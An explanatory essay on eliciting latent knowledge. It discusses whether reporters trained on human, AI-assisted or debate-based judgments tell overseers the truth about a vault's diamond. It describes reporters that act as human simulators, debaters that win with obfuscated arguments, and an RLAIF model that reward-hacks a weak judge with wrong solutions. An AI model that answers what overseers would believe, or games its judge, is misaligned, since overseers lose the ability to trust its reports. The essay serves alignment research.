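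If AI systems learn very fast, ordinary science may not keep up, so AI assistants would do much of the research and explain the results to people. It is unclear whether anyone can train such assistants safely, though debate and iterated amplification are two proposals. Christiano and colleagues assume that the training succeeds and that the assistants report their findings as honestly and as well as their resources allow, because they want an objection that holds even in that case.

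Once an operator learns that repeated access to one memory location can corrupt its neighbors, they can stage the transistor attack and label the diamond as gone. A reporter that simulates a patient human who still has the old ideas gets this case wrong. In the earlier numerical example, a human's probability that the diamond is safe falls from 50% to 2%, the same as the predictor's, when they learn the missing principle.

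### Gradient descent against research

Training with educated operators can still produce a different human simulator, which makes the best inferences it can within the best human-understandable model of the world that research can reach on the available budget. Its answers match the operators' labels, because the operators can only plan attacks that use what they have learned. Of the 1,000 thefts, it detects the 200 in group C, so the number of undetected thefts falls from 300 to 100. If each undetected theft still has a 1% chance of looking better on video than the best honest plan, the probability that at least one does falls from 95% to 63%.

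The remaining 100 thefts depend on knowledge that the predictor acquired and the humans did not. Developers train the predictor by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to improve its predictions, whether or not the changes would make sense to anyone. Research changes the human model only in ways that people understand. Christiano and colleagues see no reason to expect the two processes to acquire the same knowledge with the same effort, and either might need less effort for a given kind of knowledge. They call the counterexample "gradient descent is more efficient than science", but it requires only one principle that is easy for gradient descent to learn, hard for science to discover and useful for stealing a diamond.

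They illustrate this with AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes proteins fold into. Developers might train a more powerful successor, or a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Christiano and colleagues find it very plausible that the explanatory model would cost significantly more. Biologists could then end up relying on networks they know nothing about except that the predictions are good.

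Groups C and D differ in how much computation it takes to learn the principles behind the thefts, as an invented example shows. Suppose that training the predictor takes 100 units of computation and that the owner allows 10 more for research. Each of the 200 thefts in group C uses a different principle, which the assistants can discover and explain with 0.05 units, so group C uses up all 10 units. Each of the 100 thefts in group D uses a different principle that takes one unit. Learning all 300 principles would take 110 units of research and more than double the computation needed for the vault, even though the predictor learned them all during its ordinary training.

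A defender of the method could refute the counterexample by showing that groups of humans doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, with similar resources. Christiano and colleagues accept this as a legitimate response but don't see how anyone would show it. The defender might name lines of research and ask whether each would have taught humans the principle behind the attack. The breaker can answer "no" every time, and the defender then has to find a contradiction in those answers. The breaker never has to describe the principle and could hardly do so, since humans already have any principle the breaker can describe.

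In chess, a machine has already gone beyond human understanding. AlphaZero learned to play at a superhuman level without any human knowledge of the game. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that people had not yet been able to make full use of its knowledge, and looks for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, so that people can learn them. The paper lists three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that humans do not yet have. Only the third corresponds to what the educated labelers need. A machine that wins by examining more positions, for example, has an advantage that a more patient human would also have.

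### What a bigger budget would buy

*Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* (2022) points out that the published objection to this method concerns only its cost, and argues that cost hardly matters when guarding a diamond, because the owner loses nothing if somebody else protects a different diamond more cheaply. In the essay's example, a man at a yacht party admits that his cheap vault has lost his diamond, and his friends remind him that he had called a vault based on debate a waste of money at five times the price. The essay's best guess is that Christiano and colleagues were thinking of real-world competition between AI developers, which a story about a private vault leaves out.

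The objection seems right for the diamond's owner. Under the invented budget, anyone willing to spend 110 units on research could catch all 1,000 thefts. But the example assumes that science can discover every principle with enough research.

A reader questioned that assumption in the comments on the announcement of the ELK report, asking whether the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would consider the problem solved with unlimited computation, since its counterexample to AI-assisted science relied on the computation budget. The reader suspected that the problem would still be open. Christiano guessed that helping humans improve their understanding "doesn't work anyway, at least not without a lot of ...", though he found this less obvious and thought the counterexamples would get weirder.

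Christiano gave several reasons. The training data would still be finite, and nobody had a scheme for collecting it, so training could still produce a model with unintended goals. It was also unclear whether even a vast hierarchy of humans, consulting one another for as long as they liked, would ever work out all the science. Guaranteeing that they would seemed to him close to solving the original problem. He also worried that goal-directed processes would arise inside such a system and overtake the honest deliberation, and he did not know how to prevent this without requiring some, perhaps weaker, form of competitiveness.

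These doubts do not amount to a counterexample in the builder-breaker game, and Christiano called them "a bit of a mess". The doubt about the hierarchy matters most here. Relying on what a human would conclude after learning all the relevant science assumes that there is a point at which the human has learned it all, and that the process reaches that point. More computation lets the process run longer but does not show that it will get there.

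Another reader asked for any method that would work, even one with unacceptable drawbacks. The reply suggested replacing the superhuman predictor with a model trained to predict what humans would predict after as much science and debate as practical. That avoids the problem because the vault would no longer act on facts humans don't know. The reply offered no method that keeps a superhuman predictor and requires only a very large amount of resources, and said that finding one would be major progress.

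### Letting humans adopt the best model

If gradient descent finds better models of the world than science does, humans might adopt them. Imitative generalization is a method meant to make this possible. Christiano introduced it in 2020 as "learning the prior", and *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version with an example about dogs.

A developer has labeled dog photographs in which every husky stands on snow, and wants to label other photographs in which some huskies stand on grass. A neural network might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that a picture with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. Both rules fit the labeled photographs equally well. A person would find the pixel rule absurd, and imitative generalization uses this human sense of plausibility to choose between the rules.

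The method searches for the best piece of background knowledge, z, to give to the people doing the labeling. In the dog example, z is a set of written instructions. The steps are:

1. Define a space of possible instructions to search.
2. Ask people how plausible various instructions are, and train a model to predict their answers.
3. Ask people how likely a given label is for a given photograph if certain instructions are true, and train a model to predict those answers too.
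4. Use both models to search for the instructions with the highest score. Keep collecting human answers about the instructions currently under consideration, so that the models stay accurate as the search moves.
5. Give the winning instructions to people, ask them to label some of the new photographs, and train a final model to do the rest in the same way.

With D for the labeled photographs x and their labels y, the score is:

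score(z) = log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), summed over all (x, y) in D

Prior(z) is how probable people find the instructions before seeing the data, and P(y | x, z) is the probability they give to the correct label when they follow the instructions. Choosing the highest score amounts to Bayesian updating on all of D, even though nobody has to look at more than one photograph at a time. The neural networks only imitate people on the same kinds of cases for which people have supplied answers, so generalizing from snow to grass depends on human judgment.

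Suppose people give the wolf description a probability of one in 1,000 and the pixel rule one in 10 million. If both fit the photographs equally well, the wolf description has an advantage of log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits.

For the SmartVault, D would be a record of earlier videos and actions and what the camera showed next, and z would be a change to the human model of the world. The search is for the change that lets humans make the best predictions. A human then operates the vault with the new model and labels what happened. The change might be far too large for anyone to read, so the operator would need AI assistants to find the relevant parts and explain them.

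In imitative generalization, people have to make their own forecasts from z, and a z that does not help them gets a low score. If we instead asked the predictor to explain itself and penalized explanations that sounded suspicious, an explanation could sound good and have nothing to do with how the predictor reached its forecast.

### Finding a form that people can use

Barnes regards the form of z as a core difficulty, because z has to be able to hold everything a network could learn, be efficient to search over and still make sense to people. Text is readable but hard to search over, and some knowledge is hard to put into words. She imagines a blind person who has to label photographs from written instructions. The instructions would have to explain how to find edges by calculating with individual pixels, and would be extremely long. People are good at vision, so pictures could help a sighted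 labeler, but it is much less clear what would help anyone follow instructions about protein folding.

Barnes's alternative is to make z a neural network with notes on what its parts do, which might say, for example, that neuron 327 detects dog ears. The blind labeler could then run the network and use the detectors for ears, tails and fur without understanding how they work. But the notes could be wrong. If a note described a snow detector as a husky detector, the labels on the training photographs would be just as accurate. Barnes hopes that people would find this network implausible once they saw the supposed husky detector respond without any input from ears, tail or coat. That check works because people know what huskies look like, but they have no comparable knowledge of a principle that only the predictor has learned.

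Requiring knowledge to be readable can reduce performance, even where readable knowledge exists. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and colleagues (2026) improved a language model by having another model rewrite its instructions while its parameters stayed fixed, so whatever this process learned had to appear in the text. In two of the three settings, reinforcement learning, which changes the parameters to earn more reward, earned more reward than any set of instructions. One reader of their work noticed big similarities to imitative generalization and knew of no other experiments on it.

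Biddulph and colleagues think they could narrow the gap considerably, and showing the instruction writer examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning already helped. They also found that readable text can have effects that are hard to recognize by reading it. In a few cases, after they removed the main description of a way to cheat, phrases elsewhere in the instructions still led the model to cheat, though less often.

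### When "diamond" drops out of the model

Christiano and colleagues set these practical problems aside and suppose that imitative generalization works. They hope that the winning change would teach humans about transistors without altering concepts such as "diamond" and "robber". In the worst case, however, the best model of the world contains neither concept. Humans could still use that model to predict the video, because the search selected it for that, but it is unclear how they could use it to label anything else.

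The model might instead keep a variable named "diamond" but change its meaning, which would be as bad, or worse if nobody noticed. For example, the variable could come to mean whatever makes a diamond appear on the screen. The model would then predict the video correctly after someone hacked the camera and stole the diamond, and an operator who assumed the variable still referred to the diamond itself would label the diamond as safe.

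The human prior offers some protection, because the score penalizes changes that people find implausible. But the penalty applies only once, while the reward for better predictions grows with the data. In the dog example, suppose that for some photographs people are 50% sure of the correct label when they follow the wolf description but 99% sure when they follow the pixel rule. Each of these photographs adds about 0.99 bits to the pixel rule's score, so 14 of them are enough to overcome its disadvantage. A strange model of the vault that predicts each frame of video better by only a thousandth of a bit gains a million bits over a billion frames. To keep the familiar model, people would have to find the strange one at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ times less plausible.

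The trainers could reject any model without recognizable diamonds. A reader suggested a similar approach to ARC, in which the predictor is rewarded for using concepts that people can identify inside it. The reply was that this restricts how the predictor reasons, so someone who did not impose the restriction could build a better predictor. Christiano added that such a method would be competitive only if, for every alien model, there were a comprehensible one that performed as well. Nobody has shown that such a comprehensible model always exists.

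Christiano and colleagues call the general problem ontology mismatch, a difference between the concepts the predictor reasons with and those humans use. In the standard physics examples, humans might think about solid objects and fluids while an AI reasons about atoms, or humans might use the standard model of particle physics while an AI reasons about vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues find such examples useful but do not expect this kind of mismatch. If it did occur, they think science would have an unusually good chance of beating gradient descent, since researchers could track how the new structures make up the old ones.

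A predictor could also work at a higher level than humans do. It might forecast the course of a society using principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or wants. It would still be good at predicting what individuals say, which is what a human simulator needs.

Christiano and colleagues worry most about a mismatch between the predictor's concepts and human ones that can't be described as a difference in level. The predictor might mix rules for how to reason with beliefs about particular things, or rely on correlations that capture real regularities but have no tidy structure. When they looked at large language models, they recognized some of the computations but could not recognize many others. They consider it plausible that these systems use mostly familiar concepts, but think that nobody knows enough to be confident.

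A small experiment shows that accurate prediction does not guarantee familiar concepts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits of planets. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of gravitational forces and had it predict the rest. Its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravitation, which changed depending on the slice of data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which investigates why, notes that the failure occurred even with 20 billion tokens of training data.

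Vafa and colleagues describe what this transformer learned as piecemeal heuristics, so it is a poor stand-in for a superhuman physicist with alien concepts. If nothing in its computation tracks gravitational force, it has no latent knowledge of force for a reporter to translate. The researchers' test measures how a model adapts to new tasks, so it cannot rule out that the information is present but unused. But the transformer is a real case in which good predictions did not require the concept that humans find central. Vafa and colleagues found something closer to the diamond problem in models trained on the board game Othello, where different boards can have the same legal moves, a little like different vaults that produce the same video. When adapted to new tasks, these models tended to group positions more by which moves were legal next than by what was on the board.

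### Being handed the code

Imitative generalization might therefore leave humans with an excellent model that they cannot connect to anything they care about. Christiano and colleagues do not think this makes the problem hopeless, because understanding a model that already exists may be much easier than discovering it.

Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and give us the code, enough computing power to run it, and a renderer that turns the results into video of us walking around and talking. Without this help, humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the simulation's rules. With the code, we could pause the simulation, inspect it and compare its states with the video. We might eventually find the part that corresponds to a table or a person, and the match might be so obviously right that everything "clicks into place". The researchers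 suggest that this might take only a few years.

People who can recognize the right correspondence could use that ability to train a reporter. But Christiano and colleagues want to describe how people would recognize it, for any model a breaker might invent. Without such a description, humans and their assistants still have a model that makes great predictions and still need to find a reporter that can answer questions about it. Their search could again produce a human simulator, now one that reasons with the best model humans were able to understand.

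The comparison with a simulation is also favorable, because a simulation's code might be short and apply the same rules everywhere, so a correspondence that worked in one room would probably work in the next. The tangle of correlations that worries Christiano and colleagues most lacks this regularity. A correspondence there might seem to fit many cases and then fail in the one that mattered.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) mentions imitative generalization as one way to proceed if better human supervision is not enough. If the argument from ontology mismatch is right, imitative generalization would also need a way to preserve or recover the meaning of human concepts.

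### Writing beliefs into a simulated mind

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, proposed to skip the education and write the predictor's knowledge directly into the mind of a simulated human. His aim was to make translation into human concepts useful for prediction, so that training would produce a translator for the sake of better forecasts. He assumes a perfect simulation of the human labeler, which training cannot alter. Suppose the system has 90 steps in which to forecast the video, and the simulated human gets a third of them:

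1. The predictor works on the forecast for 30 steps.
2. An encoder converts the predictor's state into beliefs in the simulated human's mind.
3. The simulated human reasons for 30 steps.
4. A decoder converts the human's state back into a form the predictor can use.
5. The predictor works for the last 30 steps and produces its forecast.
6. The encoder writes the final state into the simulated human's mind, and a reporter reads the answer to a question from it.

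Training could go wrong if the encoder wrote in only what the human would have concluded from the video, but then the human's 30 steps would add nothing new and the forecast would be worse. It could also go wrong if the encoder wrote in useful beliefs during the forecast and misleading ones before a question. To make this harder, Turner randomly varies the human's share of the time and when the handoff happens, and sometimes lets the human reason for a while before the reporter reads the answer. After training, the human's share of the forecast can drop to zero, so the finished predictor need not be much slower than an ordinary one.

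Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, found a counterexample. The encoder could give the simulated human imaginary camera feeds, showing what additional cameras in the vault would record. In training, these feeds would be accurate and help the human with the forecast. In deployment, a sufficiently clever theft might fool the imaginary cameras too. The encoder would correctly convey what they would show, and the simulated human would conclude that the diamond was safe. Turner accepted this as a definite counterexample and estimated a roughly 90% chance that every simple design of this kind has at least one.

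In this proposal, an ideally informed human is one whose mind already contains the right beliefs. Turner observes that if a faithful encoder supplies those beliefs, the reporter only has to read an answer from them. All the difficulty is in the encoder, which has to use the predictor's state to set the human's variable for the diamond's location correctly. That is the direct translator's job. If the trainers had such an encoder, they could use it to answer the owner's questions without simulating anyone's reasoning.

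An idealized human who learns by ordinary means may therefore lack knowledge the predictor has captured, and giving the human that knowledge directly requires a translator. Making the simulated human more intelligent does not obviously help. Turner thought it would be a bad sign if his design failed with an unintelligent human, because it was unlikely to start working robustly somewhere between stupid and smart.

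Whether training can find a faithful encoder is partly an empirical question, to which a recent technique is relevant. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn another model's internal activations into text, and a third model to reconstruct the activations from that text. Like Turner's simulated human, the text is a human-readable form that the information has to pass through.

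The training objective doesn't require the text to be readable or to mean what it appears to mean. The writer and the reader are trained together, so they could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept the text readable by first training both models on ordinary summaries and then penalizing large departures from that starting point. The summaries came from a language model that was given only the text the model being studied was processing, so the writer began, in effect, by predicting what an outside observer would say.

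Further training raised the share of variation in the activations that the text could account for from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the explanations suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data. They also edited an explanation to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse". When they converted the edit back into activations, the model's rhyme changed about half the time.

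These results are an encouraging sign that a translator is learnable, at least for language models, which learned many of their concepts from human writing. But the explanations contain false details, such as the name of a king who does not appear in a text about his dynasty. They also leave out 20 to 40% of the variation, which could include a fact that matters as much as the theft of a diamond.

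## A reporter that predicts the judgment of humans helped by AI

AI assistants can educate labelers in advance, but they can also help with each case as it comes up. Suppose a labeler asks whether the diamond is still in the room. AI systems search the action log, suggest explanations and criticize each other's reasoning, and then the labeler gives a verdict. A reporter trained on such verdicts learns to predict amplified human judgment, which is the conclusion a human reaches with AI help. The exact judgment it learns to predict depends on the kind of help the labeler gets.

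### Four ways to help a judge

Iterated amplification begins with a person and an assistant that imitates people. The person splits a hard question into easier ones and hands these to copies of the assistant. To find out whether the diamond is safe, the person might ask one copy whether anything touched the camera's wiring and another whether a door opened, then combine the replies. Developers then train a new assistant to give in one step the answer that the person and the copies reached together. The person works with copies of the new assistant, and the cycle repeats. If every question splits into ten, the assistant after three rounds imitates a tree of 1,111 people, most of whom see only a small piece of the problem. A reporter trained on its answers predicts what such a tree would conclude.

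In debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. The judge doesn't have to understand the whole subject. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI writes a large change to a program and another claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The two AIs trace the function step by step until they disagree only about which version of a software library the program uses, which the judge can look up. A reporter trained on debate verdicts predicts which answer the judge would choose after hearing both sides.

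Recursive reward modeling splits up the evaluation of a task instead of the task itself. A person scores an AI's work, a reward model learns to predict the scores, and the AI trains to earn high predicted scores. The trained AI can then help the person score work on a harder task. At the SmartVault, one AI that summarizes logs and another that checks software for changes might help the labeler score a third AI's account of what happened to the diamond. A reporter trained this way gives the answer it predicts the assisted labeler would score highest, so training rewards persuasive wording as well as correct content.

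In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Evan Hubinger proposes a procedure in which one model predicts what a person will believe at the end. A second model, the adversary, gives the person an argument chosen to move their belief as far as possible from that prediction. The first model then predicts again, taking the argument into account, and the two models repeat these steps until the predictions stop changing.

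Suppose the first model predicts that the labeler will be 95% sure the diamond is safe. The adversary points to a change in the camera's software, which would reduce the labeler's confidence to 30%. It then adds that the change was a scheduled update, which raises the confidence to 85%, and no further argument changes it. Training penalizes the first model at every step for missing the final 85%, so it learns to answer 85% before any arguments are made. Developers then keep this model and discard the adversary.

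The name comes from a comparison with betting. If a share that pays a dollar for "safe" costs 95 cents, a share in the opposite outcome costs 5 cents. A trader with an argument that would lower the labeler's probability of "safe" to 30% could buy the 5-cent share and expect it to be worth 70 cents. A stable price therefore suggests that no such argument is left.

Hubinger's design requires an adversary that cares only about the current step, because one that planned ahead could get more reward by releasing its information a little at a time. Hubinger expects this requirement to be easier to enforce than the corresponding one for debate, because developers would only have to detect whether a model plans over several steps, not how far ahead it plans.

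Hubinger argues that market making covers every argument that might convince the person, whereas debate covers only the best arguments for two positions. An early reply disagreed about which method achieves more. The market maker predicts only what the person will believe based on the arguments they actually read, but debate's supporters hope that a judge who follows one path through a tree of arguments will reach the answer that the whole tree supports. With ten possible replies at each of six steps, that tree has a million paths.

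The same reply noted that a person can stop changing their mind and still be wrong. Hubinger likewise acknowledges that the process could settle on a belief that false arguments support better than true ones. A stable price is a forecast of the judge's belief, so a model that succeeds at market making is a human simulator by design. Its forecast can differ from what the model itself has worked out about the diamond. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), which applies market making to groups of language models, nonetheless recommends it for "eliciting honest beliefs from advanced AI systems".

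### A perfect procedure still gives only a verdict

Christiano and colleagues also assume here that the assistants are honest and competent. Christiano had looked for obstacles to debate and amplification and come to think that the most severe difficulties remain even in this optimistic case.

The difficulty is that labels are produced without using the predictor's variables that represent a theft. The labeler and the assistants draw the best conclusion they can from the question, the earlier video, the action log, the predicted video and whatever they have learned about the world, and training rewards the reporter for matching that conclusion. In Christiano's notation, amplification gives HumanAnswer a better P, but it does not supply c, the map from the predictor's histories to human ones.

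The debaters might be copies of the predictor, with access to everything it has computed. One could then say that the diamond is gone, but its opponent would deny this, and the judge would have to decide using evidence a human can check. If the theft relies on a principle that no human knows, the debater must first teach the judge that principle, which may take more resources than the predictor used to learn it. It is also unclear why a debater would learn to put the predictor's internal state into words, which is the reporter's purpose, when winning requires only arguments that judges accept.

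Christiano and colleagues mention an unusual form of debate that might require fewer resources. The debaters would propose whole models of the world, and the trainers would test each proposal on data. A single move could be about as large as the debater's own network. But the judge could then face the same ontology mismatch as with imitative generalization.

A perfect procedure exposes all 900 of the 1,000 invented thefts that are in groups A, B and C, as a labeler with the best affordable education would, and misses the other 100. An imperfect procedure that exposes every theft in group A but only 70% of those in groups B and C misses 250. If each missed theft has a 1% chance of looking better on video than the best honest plan, the probability that at least one does is 92% for the imperfect procedure and 63% for the perfect one.

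### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Debate can fail because one side has a trick that works repeatedly. A reporter then gains by copying the wrong verdicts, as it did with the labeler who never read the ventilation log. The trick theorists have studied most is the obfuscated argument.

In the recursive form of debate, a debater supports an answer with several smaller claims, and the opponent chooses one to challenge. The debater then supports that claim in the same way, and this repeats until the judge can check a claim directly. A dishonest debater can split a false answer so that at least one of the smaller claims must be false but neither side can tell which.

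Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an example from earlier work by Barnes, which uses a number that is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. The dishonest debater says that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. The opponent can be confident that a factor exists without knowing which range to challenge. If there are ten ranges, only one of them contains a factor, and the debater splits the challenged range into ten again each time, an opponent who guesses has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the false claim after five rounds. Otherwise, the judge checks a true statement and the dishonest debater wins.

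Obfuscation also arose spontaneously in Barnes's experiments, which suggests that training could easily lead to it. In the SmartVault, a debater defending a tampered plan might divide the action log into 10,000 short stretches and call each one harmless, even though one of them does the damage and neither debater can tell which. An earlier protocol avoids this problem by making debaters write out the entire argument in a form humans can check. For a large program, they would have to document how and why every piece of code works, and debate was appealing largely because nobody had to do that.

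### Making the opponent estimate

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, relieves the opponent of having to find the flaw. In slightly simplified form, it works as follows:

1. The prover, Alice, answers the question, and the estimator, Bob, says how probable he thinks a "yes" is.
2. Alice breaks the question into a few smaller claims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to those claims.
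4. Alice picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach something a human can judge directly.

If Alice correctly says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, she earns more the further it is from the answer that the next round supports. If she names the wrong direction, she loses by the same measure. In the example with ten ranges, Bob can give each a 10% chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a range that doesn't contain it, where Bob is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again in the next round, he is off by at most 0.01. So she gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't locate herself.

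The main theorem uses a measure of an argument's fragility, ρ, to describe how much an honest and a dishonest Alice can expect to earn. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε whenever each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being changed from its true answer. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. To overturn that conclusion, a critic has to change the answers for a quarter of the favorable studies, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs 100 claims all to be true has a ρ of 100.

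If d is the depth of the debate, the theorem gives two bounds:

- Honest Alice's expected payoff ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1), against any Bob, on nearly all questions
- Any Alice's average payoff ≤ (share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η, against a suitable Bob

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice has an expected payoff of at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. An Alice who is right half the time can average at most about 0.0020 plus η, where η allows for errors in Bob's estimates. If η is small enough, trainers could therefore tell from Alice's average payoff whether training had worked.

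The bound on Bob's computation grows with 1/η², so a small η makes it large. At a depth of 10, the honest payoff falls to about one four-millionth, and η has to be smaller than that. The bound also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice if each round has few claims and the argument is very stable, but this does not hold in general.

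The guarantee for an honest Alice assumes that she can answer every smaller claim in her argument and that the argument is stable. If no stable argument exists, she may lose even though she is right. The bound on a dishonest Alice holds without either assumption, so the protocol errs toward rejecting true answers rather than accepting false ones. An earlier preprint had an error in the main theorem because of how it defined stability, but some of the paper's authors found and fixed it. Training must also reach the equilibrium that the mathematics describes, and whether it does is an empirical question.

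The theorem covers questions whose answers have a proof that humans could check piece by piece. Its most important assumption for the SmartVault is that human judgment of the smallest pieces is correct. In the transistor attack, one such piece might be the claim that repeatedly reading one memory location leaves the neighboring ones unchanged. People who have never heard of memory corruption would accept it. Alice could then build a stable argument that the diamond is safe, Bob would have no human judgment to appeal to, and the reporter would learn the wrong answer even though the debate followed every rule.

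### How much debate helps real judges

In the experimental design closest to the SmartVault, two debaters read a text and argue for opposite answers to a question about it, while the judge sees only their exchange. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes the usual version, which takes its questions from a reading-comprehension test called QuALITY. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results. Short debates in which the judge could not consult the full text brought no improvement, but later experiments found that debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. When the debaters had no hidden text, debate did not consistently beat judges answering alone.

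These experiments test judges who lack information but would have understood the hidden text immediately. We can learn little from them about judges who lack the concepts needed to understand the evidence.

In two recent experiments, the debaters' advantage over the human judges was greater knowledge of the subject instead of access to a hidden text. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 judge factual claims about the disease before and after AI help. Carro and colleagues used 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each judge saw one debate, and about half started out with a false belief about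 the general topic.

| Subject and kind of help | Correct before | Correct after | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 19% |
| COVID-19, single adviser, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 55.9% | none |
| Technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 28% |
| Technology, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | none |
| Technology, debate and weighted group vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | 36% |

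Debate was clearly better than a single adviser, who may argue for the wrong answer unopposed. But even in the best case, almost two thirds of the errors remained. The increase from 41.3% to 57.6% also looks larger than it is, because the judges started below 50% on a two-option question, so a debate that merely confused them would have raised their score. The 507 participants were spread over five experiments, or about 100 in each, so the standard error of each result is around five percentage points. This puts the final 57.6% only about one and a half standard errors above chance.

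Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate helped people answer a related question that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a transfer of the benefit, but their statistical test gave a p-value of 1.0, so the rise could easily be chance.

Training a reporter takes many labels, so developers would want AI judges to supply most of them, but AI judges benefited less reliably from debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant. Larger panels of AI judges did not help. On panels of similar judges, those in the minority abandoned a correct answer more often than they switched from a wrong answer to the correct one.

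The debaters in these experiments did not train against their judges, which would have given them many chances to discover what fools a judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied such training on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticized it. A weaker model, kept fixed during training, judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. Each player's reward was its share of the judge's eight votes, so if six votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. For comparison, they trained one model with the same judge but no critic, and another with the correct answers.

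Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. On new problems, peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with training on correct answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. More usefully, accuracy with the critic stayed close to its peak as training continued. Developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

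This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited Bob's criticism to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, Bob's messages grew and he won almost every debate, because the judge favored long criticism. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably lead to such manipulation unless developers restrict the players. A reporter trained on verdicts from those early runs would have learned that almost every solution was wrong. But a critic sometimes needs more space to explain a real flaw, and 150 words may be far too few for a theft that depends on unfamiliar science.

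### Labelers who look inside the predictor

The judges considered so far examine the log and the video, but they could also examine the predictor. If its internal state represents a theft, a judge who can read that state can label the theft correctly even when the video looks fine. The label would then depend on information in the predictor that the other procedures don't use.

One proposal is to train the reporter on the answers of interpretability experts, who study how neural networks compute their outputs. The trainers pick a part of the predictor, ask the reporter a question about it, and compare the reply with what an expert concludes after applying every available tool. They do this for both small and large parts, hoping that the reporter will learn the experts' methods and apply them to the whole network. Experts could also study the predictor throughout its training and record when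 each concept first appears, since the network should be easier to understand while it is still simple.

Correct answers alone don't constrain the reporter enough. It could interpret the predictor's variables in any way that makes the labelers' answers true, like someone who "deciphers" an unknown script by assigning whatever meanings produce the expected text. Questions about particular parts of the network, answered by people who have studied those parts, make it harder for the reporter to do this.

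But the reporter would still learn to predict a human judgment, namely what an expert would conclude from the predictor's internals, so it would copy experts' systematic mistakes. The proposal concedes this, and also that interpretability would have to improve a great deal before anyone could try it.

How serious this is depends on how the predictor stores the relevant facts. If a single neuron recorded whether the diamond was in the room, experts could read that neuron. They would have to make sure that it did not instead record whether a human thinks the diamond is there, and Christiano and colleagues suggest checking how it relates to other neurons. The problem is hard when "diamond" corresponds to a very complicated function of the predictor's internals, perhaps more complicated than the predictor itself, because a reporter could then "make up" the structure that the experts are looking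 for.

Experts would have to choose among many interpretations by checking whether their interpretations of different parts agree and which seems least contrived. Christiano and colleagues note that anyone who could state these checks completely could use them to train a truthful reporter directly. Rewarding the predictor for being easy to study does not avoid the difficulty. Christiano expected that a network trained to contain things researchers find interesting would just develop neurons that look interesting.

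Some of what the experts find may have no human description. In 1763 people used the word "jade" for two minerals that chemists would distinguish only a century later. If a plan converted one into the other, a reporter could truthfully tell an owner of that time that the jade was still in the vault, even if only the original mineral was worth protecting. The proposal is therefore to train reporters to warn when an answer leaves out something the listener has no concept for. A cautious owner could reject any plan that triggers the warning. But as predictors improve, more plans would trigger it, and the owner would have to ignore the warnings or do without the plans.

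Interpretability researchers have meanwhile become less ambitious about explaining neural networks fully. Anthropic's team long aimed to do this by breaking networks down into understandable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has shifted toward work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

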